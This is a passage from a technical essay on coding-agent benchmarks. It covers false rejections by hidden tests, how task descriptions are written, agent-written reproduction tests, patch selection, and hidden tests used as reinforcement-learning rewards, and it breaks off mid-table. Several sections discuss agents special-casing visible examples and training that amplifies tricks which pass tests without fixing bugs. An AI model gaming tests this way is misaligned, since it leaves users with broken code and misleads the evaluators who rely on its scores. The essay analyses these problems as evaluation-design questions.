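| Part | What the writer works from | Correct solutions it should save from rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | commit messages, pull request, issue | those that would miss the point of a vague or missing issue |
| Requirements | gold patch and hidden tests | those that differ in a detail only the tests specify, such as the wording of a message |
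| Interface | public functions and classes that the gold patch adds or changes | those that use another name, signature or file |

If a test looks for an exact error message, the writer has to include that message in the requirements. This rule would have given agents the warning text in the scikit-learn task. Writers are supposed to describe what the code should do and let the agent decide how to implement it. Reviewers also removed tests that were too broad or unrelated to the description.

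One published task comes from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every book. Its import tool gets book details from Amazon and another database, and the task is to add Google Books as a fallback. The problem statement explains why this would help and which details to import. The requirements allow the tool to use Google Books only if a request sets two options, and the tool must log a warning if the search returns several matches. The interface lists four functions and two classes, including `fetch_google_book`, and gives the file they belong in. An agent could write a working fallback without knowing any of these names, but the tests depend on them.

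### Scores without the extra details

To measure the effect of the added requirements and interface, Scale Labs gave agents only the problem statement. Each run had a limit of 50 turns and $2.

| Model | Full description | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost about two thirds of their score. The comparison may be inexact, because no whole number of tasks out of 731 rounds to 8.4%, so the runs with only the problem statement may have covered a different set of tasks. The limits probably also lowered the scores, since GPT-5 reached 41.8% with the full description in the paper's main results.

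In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed only the interface and found a smaller effect. In each of the benchmark's 200 tasks, an agent adds a feature to a Python project or writes the feature from scratch. To create a task, the researchers' software runs the project's tests, records which functions they use, and cuts out the functions that belong to one feature. It then writes a description from the removed code and the tests, with the signature and import path of each function the agent must supply.

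The researchers tried three versions of the description on a random sample of 30 tasks.

| Model | Full description | Without the interface | With the tests visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 30 (10.0%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 6 of 30 (20.0%) | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

Removing the interface lowered Gemini's result by two tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex's by one. Zhou and colleagues call this "a marked decline", but GPT-5.1-Codex's result also changed by one task when an engineer revised the 30 descriptions by hand. The scores had little room to fall because the models already solved so few tasks. Agents may also have worked out some of the missing names from the rest of the description. The descriptions are long, averaging 4,818 words for tasks that extend an existing project, compared with 195 in SWE-bench.

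Showing the tests let Gemini solve 15 more tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex 13 more. The full description already contained the names, so the gain must have come from other requirements, feedback or special-casing.

### Rejected solutions or an easier task?

Scale Labs attributes the drop in its experiment to the tests rejecting correct solutions. With fewer details to follow, agents write more varied solutions, and the tests accept only a narrow range of them.

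Another explanation is that the requirements and the interface make the work easier. An agent that gets the names, inputs and outputs of several functions still has to write the code, but someone else has already divided the problem into parts.

In the formula for the measured score, the first explanation means that removing the details raises the false-rejection rate *a*. The second means that it lowers the true success rate *p*. The experiment can't separate the two, because it produces only one new score. Suppose the tests made no mistakes when GPT-5 had the full description, so that 25.9% was its true success rate, and that they never accept a wrong solution. Many combinations of *p* and *a* would then explain the 8.4%, including these three:

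| True success rate with only the problem statement | Correct solutions the tests would have to reject |
|---|---|
| 25.9% | 68% |
| 16.8% | 50% |
| 8.4% | none |

Both explanations are probably partly right. A test that calls `fetch_google_book` will reject a working function with another name. But even with the full description, strict tests didn't cause most of GPT-5's failures. In 73% of its failed runs, it never submitted a patch, mostly because of errors in using its tools. Scale Labs doesn't report how often agents failed to submit a patch when they had only the problem statement.

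Evaluators could find out how much each explanation contributes in several ways:

- Engineers could judge the patches written from the problem statement alone, which would measure *a* directly.
- Engineers could add a few lines of code that connect the names in the tests to the agent's own functions. If a rejected patch then passes, only the names were wrong.
- Some agents could get only the requirements and others only the interface. Scale Labs removed both at once.
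- Agents could get help that has no bearing on which solutions the tests accept, such as the location of the existing code that causes a bug. If this raises the score, it has made the task easier.

In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), agents asked a simulated user questions about shortened issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of the tasks on which it learned which files to change, and 37.9% of the others. The agent decided whether to ask for this information and got it on only 9% of the tasks, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that file locations, which SWE-Bench Pro's requirements and interfaces often provide, can make a task considerably easier.

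Agents can also recover some missing details themselves. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that studies the issue and the code and writes its own requirements before it attempts a fix. It resolved 17.4% more issues on average than the systems it was compared with. One Django issue didn't say what name Python uses for the compression of files ending in `.Z`. An agent working directly from the issue wrongly guessed "Z". REAgent's requirements included the correct file type, and its patch was correct.

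A test that relies on such a detail isn't necessarily unfair, because the agent can look it up. But in the pylint task, the agent couldn't have found the name `get_annotation` in the old code. REAgent's overall gain doesn't show how much the written requirements helped, since the system also tests its patches and revises the requirements when they seem inadequate.

### Descriptions that mislead or say too much

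People who write a description from the tests can make mistakes. In another Open Library task, the examples in the description had one space where the tests required two. In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI listed misleading descriptions as one of the four main kinds of fault.

Evaluators could catch many of these mistakes automatically by running every example in the description on the gold patch. In the Open Library task, the gold patch would have printed two spaces, and someone could have corrected the example before any agent saw it. This check wouldn't find a requirement that the writer left out.

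A description can also be accurate but give away too much. The requirements for the Google Books task specify what to change in four files, although Scale Labs says that requirements never contain specific code or leak the solution. The task's requirements also name the method that should save the results, `Batch.add_items`. A user wouldn't notice if the agent saved them another way, as long as they ended up in the right place.

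For each requirement, task writers could ask whether ignoring it would make a noticeable difference to anyone using the program or to any code that calls the program. If not, they should remove the requirement and also loosen any test that depends on it, because it would be unfair to test for something the task no longer states.

FeatureBench automates this writing, so it carries a similar risk. Its software takes each function's description from the comments in the removed code, or has a language model write one if there are none. Zhou and colleagues claim their descriptions guarantee that a correct solution passes the tests. But a function's signature specifies only its inputs and outputs, so the guarantee also depends on how completely the rest of the text describes the behaviour.

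### Testing what users can observe

Evaluators can also change the tests or let the agent ask for missing information. The table compares how each approach handles the two main causes of unfair rejections.

| Approach | Names that the tests use | Behaviour that the issue leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Interface description | stated | still missing |
| Requirements | stated if the writer lists them | stated if the list is complete |
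| Tests of public behaviour | rarely needed | still missing |
| Examples | usually still missing | partly clear |
| Questions to the user | usually still missing | available if the user knows it |

Tests of public behaviour check only what users of the program can observe. For example, the sympy test for `kernS` checks a function that already existed and that the issue mentioned, so an agent didn't need to be told any other names and could organise its fix as it liked.

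New features in a library are harder to test this way because other programs will call the new functions by name. The names are then part of the public behaviour, so the description has to give them, though it can leave out the helper functions behind them. Some tasks, such as reorganising code without changing what it does, add no public behaviour, so tests can check only that existing behaviour still works.

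Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark, which Artificial Analysis used for a time in place of SWE-Bench Pro, tests observable behaviour on tasks written from scratch. (A coding model trained by reinforcement learning has the same name.) According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. The solutions are never submitted to the projects, so a model can't have learned them from the projects' history.

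Datacurve's *DeepSWE* describes tests that accept any solution with the correct observable behaviour, whatever names or structure it uses. As in SWE-bench, the agent sees neither the tests nor the reference solution, and the harness grades its patch in a clean container.

If the same people write the description and the tests, they can correct a mismatch by changing either one. SWE-Bench Pro's writers had to fit their descriptions to existing tests, which they could drop but otherwise left unchanged. But someone who has just written a reference solution may overlook other valid solutions, so Datacurve's claim needs independent checks.

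*Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) starts with the most basic check, running each reference solution against its own tests. Like SWE-bench's trial run, this check can't show whether the tests accept other correct solutions.

Published results can help evaluators decide which tasks to review. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page covers 36,289 individual results. If agents that solve most tasks repeatedly fail one that weaker agents pass, its tests are worth checking.

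Writing each task from scratch takes an expert's time, whereas a script can collect thousands of pull requests. An invented task also lacks the evidence a merged pull request provides that maintainers wanted the change and accepted at least one solution.

### Giving a few examples

Examples are most useful for specifying format. A correct example can show where the spaces go more clearly than a sentence can. But a single example usually fits several rules. If a function turns "3.14159" into "3.14", it may be rounding the number or cutting it off. A second example, in which "2.718" becomes "2.72", would show that it rounds.

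An agent may special-case any example it sees, so the hidden tests should use different inputs. Evaluators should choose examples that illustrate the rule but don't include the cases they most want to test. In the number-formatting task, they could show the two examples above and keep negative numbers for the hidden tests, as long as the description says how to round them.

### Letting the agent ask

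Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much agents would gain if they could question the user who reported an issue. GPT-4o shortened the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out details needed for the fix. It also played the user who had reported the issue. The agents worked under three conditions:

- **Full:** The agent got the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and couldn't ask questions.
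- **Hidden:** The agent got only the shortened issue and couldn't ask questions.
- **Interaction:** The agent got the shortened issue and had to ask the simulated user for details, in at most three exchanges.

Questions raised scores by up to 74% compared with the Hidden condition. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score in the Full condition, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

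Agents were much less reliable when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the shortened issues and 8% of the complete ones. When the prompt stressed that success depended on having all the details, the rates were 82% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. When encouraged, Llama asked questions on more than 90% of the issues, whether or not anything was missing.

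Asking questions might help agents less with real issues than with the shortened ones. The shortened issues had fewer code snippets and error messages than naturally vague issues, so agents had more to gain from asking. The simulated user also knew which files to change and was probably more cooperative than a real user. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that some models did well in the Hidden condition because of leaked training data, which would make questions look less useful than they are.

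An agent can ask questions to clarify what the user wants, but the answers can't make up for tests that depend on a developer's private choices. The simulated user knew the issue and the discussion but not the tests, and answered "I don't have that information" to questions about anything else. The person who reported the pylint problem couldn't have told an agent to write a function called `get_annotation`, because a developer chose that name later.

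The simulated user could also see the tests, but it might then reveal the expected answers to an agent that asked for them. Evaluators could avoid this by giving the simulated user a written list of requirements instead. Agents would then have to ask good questions to get the details they needed.

### Rewriting the pylint task

The original issue, which OpenAI reproduces, asks for "something like" `a : String` when the parameter is `a: str = None`. It doesn't specify whether other types should get longer names too, or how the diagram should show that `a` can be `None`. An agent could reasonably write `String`, `str` or `Optional[str]`, Python's notation for a value that is either text or `None`.

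A fair task has to settle this, and its answer should match what the gold patch does. Suppose the gold patch writes types as they appear in the code and marks values that can be empty. The new description could then read:

> Pyreverse ignores type hints when it draws class diagrams. Change it so that the diagram shows the type of every attribute that gets its value from a constructor parameter with a type hint.
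>
> 1. Write the label as `name : type`, with one space on each side of the colon.
> 2. Write the type as it appears in the source code.
> 3. If the parameter's default value is `None`, write the type as `Optional[...]`, unless the hint already does so.
> 4. If the parameter has no type hint, leave the label as it is now.
>
> For example, if the class stores the parameter `count: int = 0` as `self.count`, the diagram should show `count : int`.

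The hidden tests could then use these parameters:

| Parameter | Expected label | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| `name: str = "x"` | `name : str` | 1, 2 |
| `size: float = None` | `size : Optional[float]` | 1, 3 |
| `size: Optional[float] = None` | `size : Optional[float]` | 1, 2, 3 |
| `size=3` | same as before the change | 4 |

An agent can work out the right label for any of these parameters from the rules, but it doesn't know which ones the tests use. If its code handled only the example, it would fail the tests. The description also leaves the design to the agent. The harness can run pyreverse on a small class and read the labels from the diagram, so it doesn't matter what the agent calls its functions or where it puts them.

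Evaluators who want to keep the original tests would need to add an interface description. The test file imports three functions, `get_annotation`, `get_visibility` and `infer_node`, from `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py`. The error message names only `get_annotation`, but Python stops at the first name it can't find, so `infer_node` might also have been missing, and the import might still fail if the interface described only `get_annotation`. Evaluators should look up every imported name in the old code and describe the inputs and outputs of each one that doesn't exist yet.

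Before using a new task, benchmark builders could give its description to a developer who has seen neither the fix nor the tests, much as contest judges solve each other's problems. If the developer's solution fails the tests, either the solution has a bug or the description leaves something out.

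## What do agents do when they must write their own tests?

An agent that can't see the grading tests can still run the tests that came with the old code. These show whether a patch has broken something, but almost never whether it fixes the issue. In *SWT-Bench*, Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran SWE-bench's existing tests before and after the human fix. On an average task, about 117 tests passed both times, practically none went from failing to passing, and 1.5 went from passing to failing. An agent that rejects every patch that makes an old test fail may therefore reject a correct fix.

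An agent can check its fix by writing its own fail-to-pass test, called a reproduction test, which triggers the reported bug. *Agentless* (2024) includes one for sqlfluff, a tool that checks the style of database queries. The test runs sqlfluff on a query that uses the functions `IFNULL` and `NVL`, and checks for two warnings, each naming the function to replace. It prints "Issue resolved" if both warnings are right, "Issue reproduced" if one is wrong, and "Other issues" if something else fails.

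An agent can confirm that its reproduction test fails on the old code. But as *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points out, this doesn't show that the test fails for the reported reason. A test with a mistake in its setup would fail too.

The agent can also test cases that the issue doesn't mention, such as empty input. It then has to work out the correct behavior itself.

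### When the code and the test share a mistake

An agent bases both its code and its tests on its reading of the issue, so a misreading can affect both. Suppose a user complains that `last_days(3)` leaves out today. On 10 May, the function returns 7, 8 and 9 May, and the user wants 8, 9 and 10 May. The agent thinks an entry is missing, adds today to the end of the list, and writes this test:

`assert last_days(3) == [7, 8, 9, 10]`

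The agent's test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, as a reproduction test should, but the patch fails the hidden test, which expects `[8, 9, 10]`. A second test with five days instead of three would repeat the mistake. The agent's own test would catch a coding error, such as adding tomorrow instead of today, but only something independent of the agent's interpretation could reveal the misreading, such as another part of the program that relies on getting exactly three days.

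Code and tests can also overlook the same case. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) gives an example from Django, whose admin pages displayed JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. A generated test checked that `{"foo": "bar"}` kept its double quotes. The first patch failed this test, so a model revised the code until it passed. The revised code converted values to JSON and, if the conversion failed, displayed the placeholder for empty values.

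The hidden test included a value that JSON can't represent and required Django to show it in Python's notation. The revised code showed the placeholder instead. The issue doesn't specify how to handle such values, so the test is arguably strict, though showing existing data as empty could mislead users.

Ahmed and colleagues measured how often patches that passed a generated test failed the official grading, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One system wrote the patches and another wrote the tests, but both used the same model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of these (21.8%) failed the official grading. With GPT-4o, 176 passed the generated test, and 58 of these (33.0%) failed the official grading. They didn't determine whether the code or the generated tests were at fault, and some of the official tests may have rejected good patches.

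Claude then revised the 220 patches that had failed the generated test, for up to 15 rounds each, and could change either the code or the test. Only 22 patches ended up passing the generated test, and 14 of those failed the official grading. Claude had changed only the code in 18 of the 22 cases, so it mostly treated the test as correct. The net gain was five tasks, after subtracting tasks that were already solved and two that the revision broke.

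When a patch passed the generated test but failed the official grading, the generated test had run a median of under 80% of the changed lines, compared with 100% for patches that passed both. An agent could measure this coverage without the hidden tests and write more tests for the lines the first one missed.

### How six models test their work

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do when they aren't required to write tests. The study analysed public records of six models working on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a program that gives a model a command line and little else. Its prompt advises testing edge cases but lets the model decide whether and how to do so.

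| Model | Tasks resolved | Tasks with new test files | Printed values per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 5.0 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file but resolved nearly as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.5. It may still have tested its code, because Chen and colleagues counted only complete Python files with names that mark them as tests. Their count left out checks typed directly into the command line and runs of the project's existing tests.

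The last column concerns what the test files contain. An assertion, such as `assert result == expected`, checks a result automatically. A line such as `print(result)` only displays it, so the agent has to judge whether it is right. The five models that regularly wrote test files printed about five values for every assertion. Most of the prints showed function results, intermediate values or other data, and more than half of the assertions required one exact value.

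These files are therefore often closer to experiments than to tests. Printing lets an agent see what unfamiliar code does before deciding what the code should do. However, the agent may accept a wrong value that looks plausible, and a file that only prints can't be used to reject a later patch automatically.

Agents ran their test files an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they resolved. Hard tasks probably cause both the extra testing and the failures, so the difference isn't evidence that testing does harm.

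### Asking for more or fewer tests

Chen and colleagues next instructed two models to write at least one new test file per task and two others to write none, then compared the results with the original runs. They also counted the tokens used. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and providers charge for them.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks where it started or stopped writing test files | Tasks resolved, before and after | Input tokens | Output tokens |
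|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write none | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write none | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

None of the changes in the number of resolved tasks was statistically significant. The changes in token use were significant for three of the four models, but not for Gemini. Kimi used almost 50% fewer input tokens and resolved 13 fewer tasks.

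The study doesn't show that the tests were useless. Kimi's true change could be anywhere from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and DeepSeek's from a loss of 5.8 to a gain of 2.2. Together, the two models solved 91 tasks they had previously failed and failed 113 they had previously solved. This suggests a small benefit from writing tests, but chance could easily explain the difference.

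GPT-5.2 resolved 359 tasks under each prompt, gaining 27 and losing 27 when the prompt changed. Each model had only one attempt per task under each prompt, so much of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Some of the new runs also used a different version of mini-SWE-agent or a different provider.

A model told to write no test files could still check its work in other ways, such as by running the project's tests. The experiment therefore measures only the value of writing new test files. An agent with no way to test its work might do much worse.

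*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) suggests another reason for the small effect. The tests a model chooses to write may matter less than testing that the surrounding software enforces, such as a rule that sends a patch back whenever a test fails. In mini-SWE-agent, nothing happens automatically when a test fails.

### Choosing among candidate patches

Generated tests have a clearer use when a system writes several solutions and has to submit one. CodeT, an early system for programming problems, generates many programs and tests, then favours programs that pass many of the tests and behave like many of the other programs.

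Agentless applies a similar idea to whole projects. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o wrote 40 patches for each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Agentless then chose one in these steps:

1. GPT-4o writes 40 versions of a reproduction test. Agentless discards those that don't reproduce the issue on the old code and keeps the most common of the rest.
2. Agentless finds the project's existing tests that pass on the old code. GPT-4o removes any that a correct fix might change.
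3. Agentless runs the remaining tests on every patch and keeps the patches with the fewest failures.
4. It runs the reproduction test on those patches and keeps the ones that pass. If none pass, it ignores this test.
5. It picks the most common patch among those left, disregarding differences in comments and layout.

Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 tasks at an average cost of $0.70, using GPT-4o's guesses about which old tests still applied. With SWE-bench's own list of pass-to-pass tests, which the benchmark's maintainers ask developers not to use, it would have resolved only two more.

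The reproduction tests were much less reliable. Agentless produced one for 213 tasks, but the human fix passed only 94 of these (44%). *Agentless* attributes this partly to issues that lack the information needed for a complete test. The fourth step limits the damage if every patch fails a bad test, but it doesn't help if a wrong patch passes and the correct ones fail. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) reports some cases in which a reproduction test favoured the wrong patch, although adding more tests improved selection overall.

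Even imperfect tests can be a useful filter. Mündler and colleagues found that patches by the agent SWE-agent that passed its own reproduction tests were more than twice as likely to be correct as its patches overall. They also found little correlation between whether a system could reproduce an issue and whether it could fix it. If code and tests always shared their mistakes, systems should have tended to succeed or fail at both tasks on the same issues.

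Choosing among finished patches may also avoid some of the overfitting that comes from revising a patch until it passes, because the patches weren't written to satisfy the test. According to *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), Agentless's patches passed their reproduction tests less often than SWE-agent's, but overfitted them significantly less. Ahmed and colleagues' results fit this, since 22% of Claude's original passing patches failed the official grading, compared with 64% of the revised ones. However, the revised patches came from tasks on which the first attempt had failed the generated test, so those tasks were probably harder.

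### Tests that reject good patches

In the newest study, *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual. They then ran the tests on 82,579 patches from other agent runs. About a third of these patches had passed the official hidden tests and so counted as correct.

An agent's own tests also have a false-rejection rate *a* and a false-acceptance rate *b*. If a share *p* of the patches is correct before filtering, then:

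share of correct patches after filtering = (1 − *a*)*p* / ((1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*))

The last column of the table applies this to a batch in which half the patches are correct. It counts a wrong patch as accepted unless the tests rejected it.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Correct after filtering, if half were before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 81% |
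| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 75% |

Filtering patches with GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would raise the share that are correct from 50% to 81%, but it would also discard half of the correct ones. This loss is acceptable for a system with 40 patches if at least one correct patch survives. It is a more serious problem for an agent with a single patch, because a mistaken test may lead it to rewrite a good fix.

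Having many patches doesn't help if the tests reject every correct one. The 50.2% is an average over tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted all the correct patches on only 28.6% of tasks, and they reproduced the issue and judged every patch correctly on only 9.2%. The second standard is harsh, since the average task has about 133 patches and one mistake is enough to fail.

Lu and colleagues also removed tasks on which a panel of agents had consistently reproduced the issue, so the results probably understate how good the agents' tests are on ordinary tasks. Some of the apparent mistakes are disagreements about behaviour the issue doesn't specify. In a task from the web server Caddy, the issue mentions neither the order of some network addresses nor an error for an empty setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order, which the official tests check, and required the error, which the official tests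 don't.

Systems can combine several tests and patches to make selection more reliable. *DPIAgent* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the issue in five different styles and writes one test for each version and one for the original. It favours tests that go from failing to passing with more of the candidate patches, because such tests are less likely to depend on the details of one patch. But if most of the patches are based on the same misreading of the issue, this method will favour a test based on that misreading.

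Voting to select a patch also needs adjusting when patches contain tests. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports that a selector designed for patches without tests often did not choose patches that included them. One remedy was to group patches by their fix alone and then prefer a patch that included a test.

Practice in writing tests may also make a model better at fixing bugs. Lu and colleagues trained one version of a small Qwen3 model on records of bug fixing, and a second version on records of test writing as well. The second version had a higher average resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified (71.8% vs. 67.5%), SWE-bench Multilingual (63.3% vs. 55.1%) and SWE-Bench Pro (50.7% vs. 46.6%). But it had about three times as much training data, and no version was given the same amount of extra bug-fixing data instead, so the gain may come partly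 from more training in general.

### When the agent's test file collides with the hidden one

An agent's tests can also cause a correct fix to fail grading. In a study of security benchmarks, Le and colleagues describe a case from Fiber, a Go web framework. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed the bug correctly, then extended an existing test in `ctx_test.go` to cover it, as a careful developer would. The extended test needed Go's network library, so Claude imported it.

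When the maintainers fixed the bug, their test patch renamed and rewrote the same test in the same file and added the same import line. A patch locates each change by matching the existing lines there, and Claude had altered those lines in both places. The standard command, `git apply`, rejects a whole patch if any part of it doesn't match. The hidden tests were therefore never added to the project, and the harness recorded a failure even though Claude's fix was correct.

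In one complete run of the 112 bugs, collisions affected up to about 32% of cases. Some of the affected patches would have failed anyway, so not every case was a correct fix that lost credit. Collisions mainly hurt agents that add tests to a project's existing files, so they can also distort comparisons between agents.

Le and colleagues avoid the problem by having their harness restore the original test files first. If a test patch doesn't apply, they also recommend recording a harness error rather than a failed fix.

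An agent's edits to existing test files can conflict with the hidden test patch. SWE-bench has been listed among the benchmarks with this weakness, though an evaluation script that restores the files would avoid it. Adding a new test file is safer, but it can still conflict if the hidden patch creates a file with the same name. *SWEPatchTest* avoids conflicts by having agents put their tests in a separate folder.

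## What happens when hidden tests are the training reward?

Developers also use hidden tests to train coding agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training software changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding agents, the score, called the reward, usually depends on whether the finished code passes hidden tests. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which presents a training system of this kind, follows SWE-bench's procedure.

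### From a test result to a changed model

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CoHARL*, use a common form of reinforcement learning. Their main run had 150 training steps, each of which works roughly like this:

1. The agent attempts 12 tasks four times each. It gets the issue and the old code, but not the hidden tests.
2. The harness runs the hidden tests on the code from each attempt and calculates a reward.
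3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the four attempts at the same task.
4. The software adjusts the model so that it is more likely to repeat what it wrote in above-average attempts and less likely to repeat what it wrote in below-average ones. A limit on the adjustment keeps one batch from changing the model too much.

Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If one of four attempts passes, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempt is 0.75 above average and the other three are 0.25 below. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the passing attempt more likely, including any pointless commands, and everything it wrote in the other three less likely. Training can separate useful commands from useless ones only over many more attempts.

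If all four attempts pass or all four fail, each attempt's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. If each of *K* independent attempts passes with probability *p*, the probability that some pass and some fail is 1 − *p*ᴷ − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

| Chance of passing | Mixed groups with 4 attempts | Mixed groups with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 56.0% |
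| 20% | 58.9% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| 95% | 18.5% | 56.0% |

A model therefore learns little from tasks it almost always fails or almost always solves. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with a reward of 1 or 0. The attempt failed, partly because this reward gives no credit for partial progress.

### Systems that train on test results

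Hidden tests can also be a simple filter for training data. Developers collect many attempts, discard those that fail, and train a model to imitate the rest. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built 2,438 tasks for this purpose from 11 Python projects that aren't in SWE-bench. As in SWE-bench, the agent gets an issue and the code before the fix. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and the researchers trained smaller models on 491 passing attempts.

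Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, collected more tasks by starting from commits instead of issues. If a commit had no suitable tests, their software generated some. A language model that could see the fail-to-pass tests then wrote the task description. That should reduce false rejections, because the description can mention what the tests require, though it may also give away expected answers. In a comparison with 400 attempts of each kind, models trained on these descriptions resolved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% for models trained on real issues.

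Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* uses the same approach on a much larger scale, with 51,000 tasks.

| System | Passing attempts used for training | Trained model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 491 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.0% before, 20.6% after |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.0% before, 34.4% after |
| CoderForge-Preview | 155,000 | Qwen3 32B | 59.4% after |

The gains in the first two rows come from both the filter and imitating a stronger model. The SWE-Gym models partly learned to keep working. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest model got stuck repeating an action on 23.8% of tasks, down from 29.4%.

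Filtering worked less well without a stronger model to imitate. When Pan and colleagues added 868 passing attempts by their own trained model to the original 491 and trained again, the score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. With a more structured agent program, a small model improved from 7% to 10% over two rounds of training on its own successes, but a larger one gained less than a percentage point. In these runs, the researchers kept at most two successes per task because a model's own successes come mostly from easy tasks.

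Reinforcement learning can do better, because it also learns from failed attempts and collects new ones as the model changes. Agentica and Together AI trained the coding model DeepSWE-Preview from Qwen3-32B without examples to imitate. The agent earned a reward only if it submitted its work and the work passed all tests. According to *DeepSWE Preview*, the model resolved 42.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, averaged over 16 runs.

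### What a model learns about tests it can't read

In a single evaluation, the agent can't use its score because it has already stopped when the score arrives. In training, each reward changes the model before its next attempt, so the model gets information about what the hidden tests accept without ever reading them. CoHARL's main run made about 7,200 attempts on 400 tasks, so the model got this information roughly 18 times for each task.

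Training on hidden tests resembles the adaptive overfitting that occurs when developers score many versions of an agent, except that the training software adapts the model automatically and keeps everything that raised the reward. If one attempt in 1,000 happens to contain a trick that passes the tests without fixing the bug, the trick will turn up about seven times in 7,200 attempts, and each time the training will make it a little more likely.

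Overfitting to the training tests doesn't directly raise a model's score on a benchmark with different tasks, which is why SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym exclude SWE-bench's projects from their training tasks. But the model can still learn habits that help it pass similar tests elsewhere, such as guessing the names developers tend to choose.

### How test errors weaken the reward

If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward equals the measured score, (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*), where *a* is the false-rejection rate, *b* the false-acceptance rate and *p* the true success rate. Collecting the terms with *p* gives:

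average reward = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

The average reward is 1 − *a* for a correct attempt and *b* for a wrong one, so the slope, 1 − *a* − *b*, is the difference between them. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the average rewards are 0.8 and 0.1, and the slope is 0.7.

If the errors are random, training still pushes the model in the right direction, but more slowly. With a slope of 0.7, improvements show up about 30% smaller in the rewards, so it takes roughly twice as many attempts (1/0.7² ≈ 2) to detect them equally well. If *a* and *b* added up to 1, the slope would be zero and the rewards would contain no information about correctness.

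Errors matter most on hard tasks, even though the slope is the same. When correct attempts are rare, most attempts that pass are wrong.

| True success rate | Attempts that pass | Wrong attempts among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | 70% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 33% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 11% |
| 90% | 73.0% | 1% |

A developer who trains a model on the attempts that pass these tests would therefore teach it many wrong solutions to its hardest tasks. Better tests would help, and so would leaving out tasks that the model rarely passes.

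### Errors that repeat

A flaky test might reject 20% of correct patches at random. An overly strict test might also reject 20%, but always the ones that give a new function a different name from the one the test uses. Both tests have the same *a*, but only the strict test's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

The table shows the rewards for four kinds of attempt at one invented task. Suppose 80% of the model's correct attempts happen to use the developer's name for a function, and 10% of its wrong attempts handle only the inputs that the tests check. Then *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1 in both columns.

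| Attempt | Average reward with random errors | Reward with repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
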